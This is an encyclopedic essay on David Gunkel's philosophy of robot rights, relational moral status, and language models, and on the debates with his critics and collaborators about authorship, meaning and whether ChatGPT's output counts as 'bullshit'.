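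The law has stretched these categories before. Corporations were made legal persons so that people could sue them. New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River because, in Gunkel's view, there was no other legal way to protect it. He takes such cases as evidence that the two categories are becoming inadequate and that lawyers need finer ones. When Byford asked whether we simply need more categories, Gunkel agreed that the law was heading that way, but warned that it changes slowly and differs from place to place. Treating the question as a legal one helps his case, because a legislature can give a robot one narrow right for a practical reason without first finding out whether the robot suffers.

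### Human welfare and corporate power

In *Robot Rights?*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk (2020) argue that the whole debate is a mistake. They draw on some of the same phenomenologists as Gunkel. In their view, being human means living in a body among other people, and machines are part of how people do this, as a cane is part of how a blind person gets around. They conclude that robots aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They reject Bryson's talk of robots as slaves for the same reason, because robots were never human and so can't be dehumanized.

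They answer the case of the kicked robot with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor. Some volunteers came away badly shaken, but the actor was unhurt. Likewise, someone who abuses a robot may harm themselves or coarsen the society around them, but they do the robot no injustice. This reply keeps nearly everything that is persuasive in Darling's argument without granting robots rights.

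Gunkel quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone's list of groups whom those in power have treated as less than human, including slaves and women, and suggests that excluding machines may come from the same habit. In their sharpest criticism, Birhane and van Dijk reply that adding robots to this list dehumanizes the people already on it. They argue that slavery was wrong because people used other people as if they were machines.

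They also discuss a delivery robot, the kind of machine Gunkel uses as an example of a harmless and practical right. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, reported that one had blocked the ramp she needed to get from the road onto the pavement. They write that asking about the robot's right to use public space in such a case "is like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

Gunkel seems not to have answered them in a paper, but he has replied to criticism of this kind. He told Byford that his opponents cling to a humanism that treats everything except people as a resource, and that this attitude has already done great damage to the Earth. He also hopes that arguing about robots will give people better ways to talk about what they owe to forests and rivers, and he thinks we should ask why *we* might need robots to have rights. These replies don't help Ackerman, and if rights for robots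 are supposed to serve the community, her complaint is evidence against this particular right.

In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argue that robot rights would resemble the rights of corporations, which have weakened workers, consumers and voters. In their introduction, which a law blog reprinted as *Robot Rights?* (2024), they warn that companies could program their products to claim a right to be left alone by the state. They compare this with gun owners' rights in the United States, which they say the Supreme Court has put above public safety.

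Gunkel also favors the comparison with corporations. He told Sentience Institute that corporations may be a better guide than animals to the legal status of AI, since people create both corporations and AI, and both are spread over many places. He emphasizes that personhood made it possible to sue corporations, while his critics point to what corporations did once they could go to court on their own behalf. Both are right about the history, because legal personhood lets a company be held responsible for its actions and also lets it claim protection. Hohfeld's scheme could help separate these effects. A law could make a robot's operator easier to sue without giving the robot any immunity, and a critic of corporate power would have little reason to object.

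### The argument in 2026

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, call Gunkel's treatment of moral patiency the most thorough available and try to turn it into policy. They agree with him that nobody has the access to a computer's inner states that tests for consciousness or suffering require. They compared seven sets of rules for governing AI and found that all treat every interaction with an AI as the use of a tool. Yet people grow attached to these systems. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed its characters' personalities, some users' mental health measurably worsened. The paper proposes "relational impact assessments", in which developers would examine the bonds that a product creates.

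In these cases, the users come to harm. The proposal would work even if the machine had no moral status, and it would put new duties on companies, which is what Birhane and her colleagues want. This may be the most practical use anyone has made of Gunkel's argument, but it does little to answer his original question of whether people can wrong the machine.

Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, who gave an AI more moral consideration if it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion. They take this as support for a relational approach, since people judge by what they can see. But a company can design a product to show all of these traits. If moral status depended only on people's responses, whoever designed those traits would have a large say in who received it.

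Other philosophers have kept the properties approach but no longer require certainty. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, asks AI companies to estimate how likely it is that a system is conscious and to prepare in proportion. Gunkel's objection that nobody can observe inner states is weaker against an estimate than against a demand for proof. His doubts about the definitions still apply, because a good estimate of whether a system has a property requires a description of that property.

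## Collaborators and the turn to language models

Gunkel first wrote about the moral status of machines alone, but many of his publications since 2020 have a co-author. The most important is Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, who developed the relational approach alongside him and later wrote with him about machines that use language.

### The partnership with Mark Coeckelbergh

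Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reached similar conclusions separately. Gunkel published "The Machine Question" in 2006, and Coeckelbergh's first papers on the subject followed in 2009 and 2010. Harris found that these papers did not refer to Gunkel, though they drew on far more of the earlier writing about robots than his article had. Coeckelbergh also seems to have been the first to call the approach "social-relational". Gunkel says in RE-WORK's *The rights question*, an interview about *Robot Rights*, that he borrowed another name for the approach, "the relational turn", from Coeckelbergh.

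At least one other philosopher had the idea early. Søraker, who worked in the same department as Coeckelbergh at the University of Twente, published "A Relational Theory of Moral Status" in 2006. The paper was inspired by East Asian views of the world as a web of relationships. Harris thinks it likely that one of the two influenced the other. Few people cited Søraker, perhaps partly because he did not pursue the subject as hard as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel did.

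Coeckelbergh brought an interest in how things appear to people. In 2010 he proposed that we stop demanding certainty about what a robot really is and look instead at how people experience its features in a particular relationship and society. Gunkel drew on Levinas and deconstruction, and in *The Machine Question* he wrote of "an uncontrolled and incomprehensible exposure to the face of the Other". Coeckelbergh's approach is easier to apply, since a researcher can go to a nursing home and record how the residents experience a robot, but can't record an exposure that is incomprehensible by definition. But Gunkel's approach can be used to criticize a custom, such as his grandfather's treatment of gun dogs. Gunkel's habit of moving between custom and the demand of the Other may come partly from combining the two approaches.

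Gunkel cited Coeckelbergh on only one page of *The Machine Question*. In 2013 Coeckelbergh reviewed that book, and Gunkel reviewed Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations*, which he called "a real game changer". Gunkel mentioned Coeckelbergh 40 times in *Robot Rights* (2018). In its acknowledgements, he calls Coeckelbergh a brilliant "sounding board" and says that their conversations at a conference in Vienna first convinced him that it had to be his next book.

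### Other co-authors

Two of Gunkel's earlier joint books have little to do with robots. He and Ted Gournelos edited *Transgression 2.0* (2012), a collection of essays on breaking the rules in digital culture. He also wrote *Heidegger and the Media* (2014) with Paul A. Taylor. By then, Gunkel was already using Heidegger's account of technology to criticize his own discipline.

The later collaborations listed by Northern Illinois University are mostly about moral and legal status. In "Moral Status and Intelligent Robots" (2022), Gunkel and the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon compare the relational approach with a Kantian one and with the argument from indirect duties that Kate Darling uses. "Beyond Ownership" (2023), with Marco Dehnert, extends the argument of *Person, Thing, Robot* from legal questions to life at home by considering relationships with robots that fall between property and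 personhood.

Gunkel's 2021 debate with the theologian Jordan Wales on personhood in the age of AI is unusual because the co-authors disagree. Gunkel argues from philosophy and law, where "person" is a status that a community confers, as it has on corporations. For Wales, a person has an inner life and can give himself or herself to others, so a machine might behave exactly like a person and still not be one. Wales also worries about how owning something that seems to be a person affects the owner. This gives him a reason to care how we treat such machines without granting them any status, which is harder to do on Gunkel's position.

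### The machine as a party to communication

In "Communication and Artificial Intelligence" (2012), Gunkel returned to his 2009 complaint about media scholars and argued that the discipline should start treating the machine as a partner in communication. His best evidence is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked whether an examiner could tell a machine from a human being by exchanging written messages with a hidden partner. If conversation is the test of intelligence, AI has been a subject for communication scholars from the start.

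Researchers now call this area human-machine communication. They treat chatbots, voice assistants and social robots as participants in communication, and study how people talk to them and what people take them to be. Gunkel was one of several people who argued for it. In 2016 he wrote about spoken dialogue systems, the technology behind voice assistants, and in 2022 he published in the field's journal, *Human-Machine Communication*. His textbook, *An Introduction to Communication and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), introduces the subject to students who may never have learned the older view.

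### Three reactions to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three decades after Gunkel became interested in machine translation. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, sort the early reactions into three groups. Some engineers were unimpressed, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who said the program was "nothing revolutionary" whatever the public thought. Other people warned that it only seems intelligent and will therefore deceive us. A few thought the intelligence was real. For example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's LaMDA system was sentient or nearly so after it told him that it was.

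According to the paper, all of them assume that we must find out what the machine really is, behind its appearance, before we can decide what to do about it. Coeckelbergh instead looks at the whole process, in which a user, a program, its developers and the language itself together produce a text, and nobody has complete control. On this view, calling the result an illusion or a "hallucination" adds nothing, because it is simply text. Gunkel's alternative comes from literary theory and, according to the paper, goes further. It gives up the idea of an author altogether, whereas Coeckelbergh still has authors, who share the work with machines.

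Gunkel relies on Michel Foucault, who argued that texts acquired authors in the modern era largely because people wanted someone to hold responsible for them. This history poses a problem for Gunkel, because if a chatbot falsely links a real person to an invented crime, that person also needs someone to hold responsible. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reply that responsibility means responding to others, and that people should discuss democratically how to build and use such systems. This is reasonable advice for legislators, but it leaves open who is legally liable to the victim.

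They also expect the charge of relativism. They answer that a society has to establish its standards of truth together and keep renewing them, because such standards are never simply given. They don't deny that there are things in the world to talk about. But most complaints about ChatGPT don't depend on an absolute foundation for truth. When it cites an article that doesn't exist, a librarian can confirm that, and the distinction between a real article and an apparent one works.

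In *Communicative AI* (2025), an introduction to language models, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel ask, among other things, whether these models are authors and whether they mean the end of writing as we know it. Korean, Taiwanese and Persian publishers brought out translations in 2026.

### Meaning without a speaker

The linguist Emily Bender says that language models have "no access to real-world, embodied referents". A model can produce the word "chair" without ever having sat on one. Gunkel accepts this but denies that it is an objection. He makes his fullest argument in *The Differance Engine* (2026), which first appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. The title combines Charles Babbage's "difference engine", a nineteenth-century design for a calculating machine, with *différance*, a deliberate misspelling by Derrida.

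The French verb *différer* means both "to differ" and "to defer", and Derrida thought that words get their meaning in both ways. We recognize "cat" partly because it isn't "cut". The meaning of a word is also always deferred, because it depends on other words, which depend on others in turn. Gunkel illustrates this with a dictionary, where someone who looks up a word finds only more words.

He thinks a language model works like this quite literally. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space. One model trained on Wikipedia uses 300 numbers for "dog". No single number means anything by itself, but together they determine how close "dog" is to "puppy" and how far it is from other words, and this is Derrida's differing. To write, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is,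 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "To be or not to be, that is the", it will probably pick "question", though "dilemma" is possible. The sense of each word depends on words the model hasn't produced yet, and this is the deferring.

Gunkel argues that if a language model can write readable prose, meaning can't depend on a speaker's mind. Derrida used the term "logocentrism" for the belief that it does, and he thought this belief lay behind the ranking of speech above writing. In his 2025 essay *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel quotes Socrates's complaint that written words seem intelligent but give the same answer however often one questions them. Chatbots do answer questions, so this particular complaint no longer fits. Gunkel follows the critic Roland Barthes, who held that readers make the meaning of a text and then credit it to an author. He also asked ChatGPT what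 Barthes would have said about language models, and it answered that Barthes would probably see them as a radical form of his own idea. Gunkel enjoys the contradiction of consulting an absent author about the death of the author.

This explains well how a text can make sense when nobody meant anything by it, but it doesn't show that the writer's mind never matters. Anyone can understand the sentence "I'll pay you back on Friday", whoever or whatever produced it, but a reader can rely on it only if somebody intends to pay. Much of the concern from Bender and other critics is about whether people should trust what a model produces, and a theory of how readers find meaning doesn't settle that.

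Gunkel discusses several objections. He answers the charge that he is playing with words by saying that the critic assumes there is a purer language in which nobody plays. He answers the suggestion that a language model could have written his essay by saying that this would confirm his argument. These answers are clever, but if every objection counts as support, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. He makes a similar move in a footnote that classes recorded images and sounds as a kind of writing, although models trained on them might seem to have some contact with a world outside language.

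Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, accepts much of this but thinks Derrida is unnecessary. His book *Language Machines* (2025) returns to Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose theory of language as a system of differences Derrida revised. According to Manley's summary in an interview with him, Weatherby holds that language models have separated language from cognition much as older structuralist theories described. Gunkel says their debate is only beginning. But in his other 2025 essay, Gunkel calls language models "structuralist machines", and most of his technical comparison needs only Saussure. Derrida adds more when Gunkel turns to authorship and the ranking of speech above writing.

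Other theorists disagree with Gunkel about how language models work or how Derrida's ideas apply to them. Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, uses Kant to argue that models build their own internal representation of reality, and so involve more than relations between signs. Cayley, in *Literature*, considers poststructuralism, the movement to which Derrida belonged, essential for criticizing the idea that text is data, whereas Gunkel uses it to explain why processing text as data works so well.

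### The quarrel over "bullshit"

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published the article "ChatGPT Is Bullshit". They took the term from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who try to hide the truth, from bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. They argue that ChatGPT produces text that sounds right without any concern for whether it is true. They call this "hard" bullshit if ChatGPT also intends to mislead people about what it is doing, and "soft" if it doesn't. They are confident only that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

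The three explain why the word matters in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. "Hallucination" suggests that something went wrong on a particular occasion, but on their account the program does the same thing whether its answer is true or false, so it is bullshitting even when it is right. This is a useful warning to anyone who thinks a chatbot checks its facts and occasionally makes a mistake.

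In his two essays on writing, Gunkel argues that calling a model's output meaningless or bullshit is hasty, since readers find meaning in it. This misses Frankfurt's point, because bullshit usually has a clear meaning. A politician's empty speech would not work without one. "Cut the Crap" (2025), which Gunkel wrote with Simon Coghlan, does better. In *Output first*, a talk on the dispute, Wyatt finds three arguments in the paper.

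One is that developers train models to give correct answers, and such models appear to track the truth. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that a bullshitter paid for true statements will make more of them and still not care. But it is unclear what "not caring" could mean in a program, except that its answers don't depend on what is true. If training makes them depend on it, the charge of complete indifference looks wrong. This may be the best argument in the article, but it is a problem for "The Différance Engine", because a model that tracks the truth has some connection, however indirect, to things outside the text.

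Gunkel and Coghlan also argue that the comparison treats the machine too much like a human being. Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is doubtful that a language model could care about anything. Finally, they argue that a useful account should pick out some answers and not others. They would call output bullshit if it is false, illogical, shallow or falsely profound, whatever process produced it. Wyatt gives the example of a chatbot that lists five nonexistent articles and another that finds real flaws in a draft paper. Hicks and his colleagues have to call both answers bullshit, while Gunkel and Coghlan can limit the word to the invented list.

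Wyatt mostly agrees with them but points out that they never give a full definition. He suggests that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the inquiry's aims. One of his cases, from the philosopher Florian Cova, is a waiter who describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The description is roughly accurate but doesn't help the customer choose a dish. But the definition also covers a doctor's careful but mistaken diagnosis, which few people would call bullshit. Frankfurt's definition excludes honest mistakes because it depends on how the speaker came to make the statement. An account based only on output has no obvious way to exclude them.

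Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, also rejects the charge against ChatGPT, but says that Gunkel and Coghlan answer it only in part or not on its own terms. That seems fair, since they largely replace Frankfurt's question about the speaker with one about the text. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they think the human mind is the wrong model for a chatbot's errors. This criticism may not apply to Gunkel and Coghlan's use of "bullshit", which, like "nonsense", describes a piece of writing rather than a state of mind.

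### Managing anthropomorphism

Gunkel's next introductory book, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is for students in the humanities and social sciences. Polity scheduled it for publication on about 18 September. The book starts with the question of what AI is and explains the basic terms. It then covers language processing, language models and computational creativity, and ends with a chapter on living with AI.

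That month Gunkel also discussed anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they were human, in *When AI Answers Back* (2026), an interview on the blog of Tenderium, a procurement company. The interviewer, Mykyta Zhukov, mentioned people who plead with a car that won't start, and asked whether AI is different because it answers back. Gunkel called this "not a difference in kind, but a difference in degree". He returned to the problem of other minds, this time to argue that people anthropomorphize one another too. He thinks engineers who tell the public to stop anthropomorphizing are asking the impossible. "Anthropomorphism is a feature", he said, and the challenge is to manage it better, individually and collectively. He had already called it a human feature in his 2020 podcast with Byford, before ChatGPT existed.

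This fits awkwardly with "Cut the Crap", which criticizes other philosophers for making a chatbot too human. Gunkel could answer that managing anthropomorphism includes objecting when it misleads people, as he thinks it does there. But then he needs a way to tell when it misleads, and the obvious one is to compare how the machine seems with what it is. The simplest practical measure, a rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines, raises a similar difficulty. In 2023, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel called such a rule sensible "at first sight", but then proposed dropping the distinction between appearance and reality on which it depends.
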